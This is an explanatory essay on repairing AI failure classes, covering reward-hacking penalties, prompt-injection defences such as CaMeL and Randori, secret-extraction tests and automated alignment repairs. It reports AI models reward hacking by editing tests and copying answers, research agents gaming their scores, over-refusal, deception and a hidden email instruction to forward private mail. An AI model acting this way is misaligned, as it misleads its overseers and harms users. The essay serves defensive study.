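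The model gave the right answers about hacking, which makes a repair harder to judge. A supplier might ask the postage agent whether cheating on a test justifies other bad behaviour, get a sensible reply, and learn very little about how the agent would behave after more training.

### Altering internal representations

The remaining repair acts on the model's activations. Wu and Tang used 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In each pair, one sentence described exploiting a measure and the other described doing the job properly. The average difference between the activations gave them a "shortcut" direction. During reinforcement learning they scored each attempt by how strongly it pointed in that direction, compared with other attempts at the same problem. They then adjusted the reward $r$ of every attempt with an above-average score $z$:

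$$r' = r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z)$ is a number between 0.5 and 1 that increases with $z$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, a suspicious attempt keeps up to half its reward, so hacking can still earn a positive reward. With $\alpha = 2$, the adjusted reward is zero or negative. This probably explains why raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%. A legitimate solution with an above-average score also loses its reward.

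These are the hack rates after each of the three repairs that Wu and Tang applied with the loophole open:

| Repair during training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering away from the shortcut direction while generating attempts | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Penalty from the shortcut direction | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The internal penalty did best, and it needed no labelled examples of coding hacks. But it left far more hacking than closing the loophole did, and the researchers acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler. Their method would be more useful for hacks that file permissions can't prevent.

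*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* reports results for steering a finished model, Qwen3.5-27B, without retraining it. Its researchers took directions from transcripts in which the model worked on coding tasks with faulty tests. Besides ordinary steering, the researchers tried capping, which changes the activations $h$ only when they point too far in the hacking direction $v$:

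$$h' = h - \max(0,\; v\cdot h-\tau)\,v.$$

The method changes nothing if $v\cdot h$ is below the threshold $\tau$, and otherwise subtracts the excess. In the postage agent, a cap might do nothing while the agent worked out the prices, then take effect when it began planning to change the fifth test.

The model originally hacked 27% of the impossible tasks. The best settings reduced this to between 0% and 3% with little change in how many ordinary problems it solved. The test used only 30 tasks, which the model attempted twice each.

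The researchers then tried the method on written tasks with no coding, where the model hacked 42% of the time. Steering with the average difference between hacking and declining to hack in the coding transcripts reduced this to 28%. Another direction, optimised to make honest statements more likely in coding tasks, reduced it to 23%, and refitting that direction with statements better suited to the new tasks reduced it to 6%. But both optimised directions made 11% of the answers degenerate, compared with 4% without steering, so part of their improvement may have come from breaking the model's answers. The simpler direction produced almost no degenerate answers.

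A repair built from coding therefore reduced hacking elsewhere by a third or more, but the researchers used 91 of the written tasks to choose how strongly to steer before testing on the other 309. A developer who had never seen hacking outside coding couldn't have set the strength this way. The direction may also capture something broader than hacking. When the model wrote short stories, steering towards hacking made the main character lie more often, and steering away made lying somewhat less common.

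### Current practice

Developers can combine several of these repairs. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the company trained its newest models, largely on coding tasks. A common hack was to look up the answer. For example, when the model had to fix a bug in an old version of a public program, it downloaded a newer version and copied the fix.

Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi had the model identify its faulty reasoning in hacks from early experiments, revise that step and continue honestly. It then trained the model on these corrected examples. The company reports that this improved the model's behaviour but gives no figure for the effect.

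Xiaomi also closed loopholes in the tasks by removing leftover files that revealed solutions, deleting later versions of the code and restricting network access. An AI agent then searched the tasks for remaining exploits and found many that Xiaomi's staff had not seen. The company fixed those, ran the agent again and found more, and repeated the process until the agent could find none.

During training, an AI grader set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer. Staff also audited attempts regularly, since the model could discover hacks that the search had missed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. That is a good result for a large training run, but it excludes any hacks that the company's checks missed. The repeated search also shows how incomplete the first repairs were, even though the company knew what kind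 of hack to look for.

The grader may also have helped with related failures. In separate comparisons, models trained without it increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation checks and changed settings to suit the evaluation, while models trained with it made smaller and more precise changes. The grader also rewarded good workmanship, so the penalty on hacks may not be the only cause of this improvement.

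### How much cheating remains

Reward hacking was still common enough in June 2026 to spoil a measurement of a leading model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

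Leaving those attempts out didn't solve the problem, because METR then lost its data on several of the longest tasks. The estimate became 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

The result doesn't show which repairs OpenAI had tried, so we can't conclude that any particular one failed. A higher detected rate could also partly reflect better detection. But whatever OpenAI had done about earlier hacks, it had not eliminated the whole class of reward hacks. Besides resulting in bad code, the hacking meant METR could no longer tell whether the model could reliably handle a day's work or several weeks' worth.

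## Removing a class of failure by changing the system's design

After using penalties, filters or retraining, a developer still has to estimate how often the failure still occurs. Programmers have sometimes avoided this problem by redesigning software so that a whole class of failure can't occur. They need a rule that every failure in the class would break and a mechanism that always enforces it, but they don't have to foresee every attack or mistake.

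### Two classes of software bug

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a bank's website asks for a customer's name and looks up the balance. An unsafe version of the program joins whatever the customer typed onto the end of a command:

```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = " + name
```

The database receives a single string and can't tell which part the programmer wrote. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, perhaps making it return every customer's balance. This is SQL injection. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software-security nonprofit, recommends a parameterized query instead:

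```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The programmer writes the whole command in advance, with a question mark where the name would go, and the program passes the name to the database separately as a value. Whatever anyone types, the database looks for a customer whose name is exactly that text, so nobody has to recognise malicious input.

The protection has limits. A question mark can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so programmers have to restrict those names to a fixed list. Preventing someone from typing another customer's name to see their balance requires a separate check on whose balance each user may see. The technique also protects only the queries that use it. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced it in 2004. Twenty years later, the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an alert after attackers used SQL injection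 against a file-transfer product and compromised thousands of organisations. The alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), describes the defect as persistent even though the remedy is well known.

Memory-safety bugs are another example. A program written in C or C++ can read or write outside the memory set aside for it, which attackers exploit to steal data or take control. The language Rust prevents most such errors by checking programs before and while they run. Google has written a growing share of new Android code in Rust, and Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google (2024) reported that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over the same period. The company thinks its work on the safety of older code may also have helped.

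Memory-safety bugs fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, estimates 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 historically for Android's C and C++. The Rust figure comes from a single bug in roughly five million lines, which Google caught before release. One bug is a small basis for an estimate, but even if Google had missed 99 others, the rate would still be 50 times lower than for C and C++. The bug was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the code where programmers do some of the checks themselves. These bugs are therefore still possible in Rust, but they are largely confined to marked passages that reviewers can examine closely.

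### Why a language model has no such boundary

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection because the email assistant receives the user's request and the attacker's text together. But a database can separate commands from values because SQL has a grammar. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and no part of that calculation is reserved for instructions. A developer can put markers around the email or train the model to ignore commands inside it, as with StruQ and MetaSecAlign, but this only makes the model tend to ignore them, and an attacker can try to overcome that tendency.

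In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning about comparing the two attacks. Its author, David C, a technical director at the centre, had noticed that security professionals who know SQL injection often misunderstand prompt injection. He argues that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. He advises developers to assume that an attacker can misdirect the model, and to limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. For example, a model reading text from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider.

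Developers have made similar admissions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of the hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. Some targets therefore probably resist much better than others, though most gave way within a hundred attempts.

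### CaMeL on one email task

The software around the model might be able to maintain the boundary if the model can't. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL, a system that does this with two models. As Garby, Gordon and Sands explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), one model plans without ever reading untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but never acts. The programmer Simon Willison had proposed this division of labour earlier.

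Suppose a user writes, "Find Priya's latest email and send Tom the meeting date she proposes." CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and the list of available tools. Before anything opens an email, it writes a short program:

```
email = latest_email(sender="Priya")
date = ask_reader("Which date does she propose?", email)
send_email(to="Tom", body=date)
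```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches Priya's email and stores it in a variable that the planning model can't see.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the reading model, which has no tools. This model returns a date, and the interpreter stores that too.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. Before sending the date, it checks this record against a security policy, which might allow Priya's words to go to a colleague but not to a stranger.

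Suppose Priya's email contains a hidden instruction to forward private correspondence to a stranger. The instruction may fool the reading model, but the model can only return the wrong text as a date. No line of the program forwards correspondence, and the email can't add one, much as the name in a parameterized query can't add commands to the query.

As Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, planning first guarantees which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions, but not the values those actions use. An attacker could therefore still make Tom receive the wrong date. If the user had asked the assistant to write to whomever Priya names, the attacker might even choose the recipient, and only the policy check could prevent it.

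### What the guarantee costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with hidden injections, while an undefended agent completed 84%. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop in task completion when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policy checks off, but only 18 with them on. These figures don't contradict the 77%, because they cover only banking and Garby and colleagues built a competing system. They do suggest that most of the drop comes from checking values rather than from planning first.

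Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack requires an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, an attempt to steal money generally fails if the user asked only for a summary of recent payments. In the other 47, the plan might already contain the action the attacker wants, so planning first may not be enough.

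Their own agent, Randori, tries to keep the checks without losing so many tasks. In the simplest version of their system, each value $v$ carries a set of labels $L(v)$, which may include U for untrusted and S for secret. A value computed from $a$ and $b$ inherits the labels of both:

$$L(f(a,b)) = L(a)\cup L(b).$$

A tool that sends money can then refuse any amount or recipient labelled U. Randori's planner can also "endorse" a particular piece of untrusted data, which removes the U, but it has to write the endorsement into the plan before it sees any outside text. These are the results with MiMo-v2.5, the one model that Garby and colleagues tried in all four configurations:

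| Agent | Runs completed without attacks, of 48 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 31 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, endorsement not allowed | 26 | 0 of 432 |

The difference between 34 and 31 means little with so few tasks. Two attacks succeeded against Randori when it used GPT-5.2. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding endorsement blocks this attack but also prevents the agent from paying legitimate bills this way.

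Garby and colleagues used a computer to check a mathematical proof that their system tracks labels correctly. They found two ways for secrets to leak past the tracking in CaMeL, which has no comparable proof. But no proof about labels can ensure that a system distinguishes a genuine bill from a forged one. Garby and colleagues report that other systems of this kind have failed on similar cases, and regard such failures as a limit of the whole approach.

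### Extending the design to other agents

CaMeL works best when an agent has a short list of tools with known effects. A web page is harder to plan for, because clicking on the same point of the screen might log the user in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write branches for everything it might encounter. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo. The agent retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. An attacker still couldn't add an action to the plan, but could mislead the model that reads the screen into choosing a harmful branch. A policy on email recipients has no obvious equivalent for clicks, so Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against this kind of attack to be probabilistic.

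*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) identifies the same obstacle for web agents, since neither browser actions nor a website's underlying interfaces give the planner a complete list of actions with clear meanings. *SPA* (2026), which addresses agents that keep information between requests, stores results with their labels and calls the planner only once per request. If a plan fails, the planner doesn't get the error message, because an attacker might use it to influence the next plan. This also prevents the agent from correcting its plan.

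Some tasks don't allow strict separation. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of asking an assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar. The planner can include a step that adds an entry, but whether that step runs and what it writes must depend on a stranger's text. CaMeL asks the user for approval in such cases. People who must approve many requests may stop reading them, and an attacker can try to make a bad request look ordinary. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) proposes the more flexible approach of having a language model judge changes to the plan without seeing raw outside text. That may allow more tasks, but it makes security depend partly on a model's judgement again.

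Researchers have mostly tested these designs on static attacks. Trained defences also looked strong against static attacks until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company makes agent-security tools, ran a small adaptive test on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack revised to get past it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test used one hand-written attack on one small model, and the revision may have made the attack less persuasive to the agent itself. The agent also completed fewer tasks under attack with Progent, 27.1% compared with 45.2% without it.

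### A filter that leaked nothing

A much simpler safeguard did very well in an adaptive test in April 2026. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, such as an access token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking system then tried to extract them through the chat, sending ten messages per round and revising its approach according to the replies. Across nine configurations it made more than 20,000 attacks. The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1, and treated 0.9 as a critical leak, roughly equivalent to revealing all three secrets at once:

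| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening of the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Higher stated priority for the system prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All of the defences together | None in 500 rounds |
| All of them except the output filter | None in 500 rounds |

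The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 further attacks on the two configurations that included it, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. They conclude that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. This is true of each such defence used alone. The combination without the filter leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.1, too low for a complete secret.

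The filter checks only for exact text, so it would miss a secret that the model reworded or encoded. The researchers' scoring also looked for exact text and would have missed the same leaks. The count of zero leaks therefore shows that the filter reliably blocked exact copies of the secrets, but reworded or encoded versions could still have leaked. The main tests used only one model, with its safety filters switched off, and no attack extended over several messages. Deep and colleagues mostly work for a company that sells this kind of testing.

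The other recommendation comes closer to eliminating the whole class of failure. If a separate service holds the access token and uses it on the model's behalf, the model never receives the token and can't reveal it in any wording. An attacker might still get the model to misuse the service, so the service needs its own restrictions.

### What a failure must be like

Moving a safeguard outside the model is not enough to eliminate a class of failure. The message screening in Deep and colleagues' test ran before the model saw anything, and it was the first defence to break because it had to anticipate every way of phrasing an attack. A developer can prevent a class of failure by design only if two conditions hold. Someone must be able to define the failure exactly enough for a program to detect or prevent it, and every instance must pass through a point that the program controls. *Trustworthy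 Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) traces the second condition to computer-security principles from the 1970s. In an email assistant, the tool call is such a point, because the assistant can't send anything without it.

Sycophancy mostly fails both conditions. It is a property of the reply itself, so there is usually no separate action to block. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions don't prevent harm done through text, such as a misleading summary. A developer could filter the text, but would need an exact rule. Software could catch a chatbot agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5, but it couldn't calculate how much encouragement to give a woman who plans to quit her job and sell candles.

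Isolation might prevent a little more sycophancy. One model could remove the user's opinion from a factual question, and another could answer without seeing it. The answering model couldn't defer to an opinion it never received, but the first model might leave hints of it in the question. The system would also lose useful information, since a user who objects to an answer is sometimes right, and nobody can advise the candle seller without knowing what she intends to do.

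Design changes can prevent some kinds of reward hacking more easily than others. The postage agent's test edits meet both conditions, because "this file must not change" is an exact rule that the operating system can enforce. Zhong and colleagues' read-only tests worked this way and didn't depend on what the agent had learned. Hard-coded answers are more difficult to define. A rule against listing prices in the code would also reject honest work, since a real postage tariff may well be a table of prices. The five tests can't distinguish the two, because they don't specify what other parcels should cost.

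With a complete specification, the supplier could close the proxy gap itself. This is possible for Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, and it might be possible for the postage firm. If the firm accepts parcels of up to 30 kilograms and weighs them to the gram, a computer could quickly check all 30,000 prices, and a function that hard-coded every one of them would be correct. Few programming jobs can be specified this completely. When a firm asks an agent to fix a fault without breaking anything else, nobody can list every result that would count as success.

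## Testing a repair on failures it was not built for

When nobody can list every correct result, a developer has to judge a repair from a sample of cases. That sample has to include similar failures that the developer didn't use to make the repair.

Suppose the developer of the chatbot that agreed that 18 − 12 is 5 has trained it to stand by what it knows. A reasonable test of that repair has five steps:

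1. Before training, write down which failures should disappear together, and why. The developer might think the chatbot knows the right answer but gives it up when a user wants a different one. That predicts improvement on geography as well as sums, but not necessarily less flattery.
2. Collect several tests of the class from distinct sources, so that they don't all share the same phrasing, subject or scoring mistakes.
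3. Keep at least one as a held-out test. Whoever makes the repair shouldn't see its questions, or its scores while the repair can still change.
4. Test ordinary abilities and harmless requests. The chatbot should still follow instructions and agree with users who are right.
5. Have a person or another model talk freely with the repaired chatbot and try to bring the failure back.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), followed much the same procedure for ten kinds of failure. AI agents made the repairs, but the tests would work equally well on repairs made by people. Before accepting a test, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 of the model's responses to check that the answer key was right and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question.

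They also required each held-out test to involve the same mechanism as the tests used in the repair, but in a different setting. For example, lying under pressure and lying because a user said to are both deception, but a repair for the first may not affect the second. This requirement avoids judging a repair on failures that have a different mechanism, but the more narrowly a developer defines the class, the easier the held-out test is to pass.

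### Headroom closed

Raw gains on different tests are hard to compare. A rise from 90% to 95% is much smaller than one from 40% to 70%, but each removes half of the remaining failures. Headroom closed measures the gain as a share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one:

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}.$$

The baseline is the model's score before the repair, and the optimum is the best possible score. A perfect result gives 1, no change gives 0, and a model that got worse gets a negative number. The measure is unreliable when the baseline is close to perfect. If a model starts with 98 correct answers out of 100, one more correct answer gives it a 0.5. Chen and colleagues therefore used only tests where the model started below 90%. They also excluded baselines under 5%, since a model that almost never gives the right response may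 be unable to.

To combine $n$ tests, they took the geometric mean:

$$G = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_n)^{1/n},$$

and set it to zero if the model failed to improve on any of them. Suppose the chatbot's developer compares two repairs on three tests. The percentages below are the share of good replies, with the headroom closed in brackets:

| Test | Before | After repair A | After repair B |
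|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects false facts | 60% | 96% (90%) | 76% (40%) |
| Criticises weak business plans | 50% | 55% (10%) | 70% (40%) |
| Warns against stopping medicine | 20% | 36% (20%) | 52% (40%) |
| Ordinary average of headroom closed | | 40% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of headroom closed | | 26% | 40% |

The ordinary average makes the repairs look equally good, because repair A's success with facts makes up for its weak results elsewhere. The geometric mean multiplies the results, so one small number lowers the mean. If repair A had left the business-plan score at 50%, its geometric mean would have been zero, however well it did on facts.

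The geometric mean may be low because the repair is too narrow or because the tests cover more than one class of failure. If flattery has a different cause from agreeing with false facts, repair A may have worked as well as anyone could reasonably expect. The developer needs the individual results to decide which explanation is more likely.

### Ten failures in small models

Chen and colleagues gave the repairs to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used the scores to plan its next attempt. The agents knew the names of the three to five tests they were optimizing for but never saw the questions, and they weren't allowed to copy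 answers from a stronger model.

The models under repair were five open ones with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the researchers chose a model with plenty of room to improve. These are the results for the best method on the optimized tests, along with what was new in each held-out test:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | What is new in the held-out test | Headroom closed |
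|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure instead of doing what the user wants | Choices in text-adventure games | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | Other incentives to deceive | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in what it reads | An agent with tools | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Another family of jailbreaks | 67% |
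| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people, other occupations | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | Another regulation | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Other games from the same collection | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries | 40% |
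| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's stated belief | Another dataset, with repeated pushback | 26% |

Each figure is the best of between 44 and 221 attempts, so luck probably inflates it a little. Anthropic reports an average of 85% for deception across several runs, so at least that result is repeatable. The 96% for reward hacking is weak evidence about the postage agent, because those tests mostly concern choices about rewards and tampering with a grading rubric rather than programming.

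The researchers found agents cheating on the tests in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score through random variation. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a test. None of the 39 attempts became a reported repair. A developer under pressure to show progress might be tempted to do the same, which is a good reason to make the held-out test inaccessible rather than ask people not to look at it. Chen and colleagues kept theirs under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read.

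Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers were also asked to propose repairs for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

For deception, the best human idea and the best automated one relied on the same diagnosis. A model may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, yet name another city when the user offers a tip for a pleasing answer or puts the wrong city in a passage for it to continue. Both repairs trained the model to give the same answer with or without such pressure. A model trained this way could learn to contradict whatever a user adds, so the agent wrote pairs of examples that differed only in whether the added statement was true. To do well on both, the model had to respond to whether the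 statement was true.

### Results on tests the agents never optimized

The top-ranked method improved the held-out score for all ten failures. This is good evidence that the repairs worked beyond the tests they were built on, though some held-out tests differed more from the original tests than others. The power-seeking repair only had to work in new games from the same collection, while the prompt-injection repair had to carry over from text tasks to an agent using tools.

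The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers trained each larger model with the same method, so the result shows that the method transferred, not the repaired weights. Some of the larger models came from a different developer, which makes it less likely that the method worked only because of a quirk in one model family.

For this comparison and the audits, the researchers picked whichever of several leading methods did best on the held-out test. They acknowledge that they therefore used the held-out test to help choose the repair, and they treat the audits as the real test because they didn't use audit results to choose anything.

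The audits used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a situation and talks to the model being tested. A judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and judged them, and they lasted one, three or five turns. The repaired models scored better than the originals for almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

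The size of the improvement varied a lot. In three-turn conversations, the prompt-injection repair lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, while the deception repair lowered it from 7.5 to 5.7. If 1 is the best possible score, the first repair closed about 86% of the gap and the second about 28%, though these shares are rough because the audit scale may not be even. On the tests they were optimized for, the repairs had closed 79% and 82% of the gap, so they would have seemed about equally good to someone who saw only those results.

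Better test scores didn't always mean better audits either. For the same two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the ranking:

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

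Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. There may have been nothing more to learn from the tests by then, or the small models may have been near their limit. With only four methods per failure, slow but steady improvement is also possible. The lowest-ranked deception method had improved on every optimized test but still made the model more deceptive in conversation.

Methods transferred less well in an earlier study. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They tested two methods discovered on chat data in mathematics and coding. One worked on both, but the other failed on coding. When they tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was only 0.5 points, which could have been noise. They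 suspect they applied it poorly, but also say such methods tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents found them on.

### Repairs built against one test

To see whether using several tests mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents repair prompt injection using a single test. They then ran the winning method on the others:

| Test | Used in the repair? | Headroom closed |
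|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

The repair did almost as well on InjecAgent as on the test it was built for, so the researchers oversimplify when they conclude from the two Tensor Trust results that the repair was specific to the surface features of one test. InjecAgent is also the main study's held-out test for prompt injection. A developer who used it as the only held-out test would have approved this repair and missed both failures on Tensor Trust.

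The tests may not all measure the same class of failure. Tensor Trust takes its attacks from an online game in which players try to defeat each other's instructions, while InjecAgent hides instructions in the results of an agent's tools. A model could learn from a repair to ignore commands inside data without learning to protect a secret from someone addressing it directly. In that case, the repair would have generalized across one class of failure, but the Tensor Trust tests would have measured a different class.

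The jailbreak comparison was larger. Three teams of eight agents each optimized for one test, using the same small model. They trained and scored 453 methods, of which 405 passed the checks on general ability and over-refusal. The typical agent's best method closed a good share of the headroom on its own test:

| Test the team optimized | Headroom closed by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
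| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

When the researchers evaluated each team's winner on three other scores, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. For every team, one of the three scores rose and two fell.

That average is hard to interpret because it combines resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to help: one of the three scores is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. A repair that blocked more unfamiliar jailbreaks but refused more harmless requests could come out near zero. Such a repair would still be poor, but for a different reason than failing to generalize. It would be better to report jailbreak resistance and willingness to help separately.

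In these runs, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed much more of the headroom than those that passed. Among methods optimized for StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. For HarmBench, they were 80.1% and 28.6%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless prompts.

### What the repairs cost

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the check could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a fall in all ten is probably not due to chance. The reward-hacking repair, which had the best score on its own tests, lowered its model's school mathematics score by 10 points. The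 researchers claim only that their check rules out a collapse in these abilities.

Instruction-following may suffer because several repairs teach a model to ignore part of what it reads. A request to answer in bullet points can appear in the same place as a manipulative remark. The agent working on deception anticipated this and added examples of harmless formatting requests that the model should obey. Its repair was still among the five with the largest drops.

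Refusal was the main side effect when agents tried to repair ten failures together. In two runs of a week each, teams of twelve agents worked on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using Petri to score them. The researchers combined the scores by taking the geometric mean over the failures that improved and multiplying it by the share that improved. They rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model.

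On the smaller model, the best accepted version scored 21.6%, while the best rejected version scored 48.0%. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the check, a developer would naturally have chosen the higher-scoring version, which would have refused more ordinary requests.

Repairing one failure didn't generally make another much worse in these runs. Of 340 versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, 116 improved on all ten failures. Assistance with harmful activities got worse most often, in 135 versions, but usually by a small amount. The agents were optimizing for all ten failures, so the results don't show whether a repair for sycophancy alone would also have reduced deception.

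### A repair to a leading model

The small models were very different from the systems most people use. Chen and colleagues therefore gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to train. The early version had received some initial training relevant to alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not invent a new training method.

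In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, closed 72% of it. According to Anthropic, the agent's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own procedure.

This is less impressive than the two percentages suggest. Sonnet 5 was optimizing its score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65%, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The audit also covered only ten failures, whereas a company's full training has to address many others. A fairer comparison would audit both models for failures that Sonnet 5 hadn't tried to repair.

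The researchers didn't test whether any of their gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer that adds coding or agent training after the repair would therefore have to run the held-out tests again.

### A class or a larger patch

Chen and colleagues recommend optimizing for as many tests as possible. With more tests, a repair is less likely to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one of them. But once a test has helped shape the repair, its score is no longer evidence about related failures. A model might also pass five tests by learning five narrow habits, which would be a larger patch rather than a repair of the whole class.

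The sycophancy results look somewhat like this. The best method closed 68% of the headroom on a test of writing feedback and 33% on Cheng and colleagues' test of advice on personal conflicts. The overall figure of 26% implies only about 8% on the remaining test, on factual answers. When the experiment allowed only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 37% on feedback and 1% on personal conflicts. This pattern fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' evidence that sycophancy consists of several separable behaviours, though a single cause could also produce uneven gains because the tests differ in difficulty.

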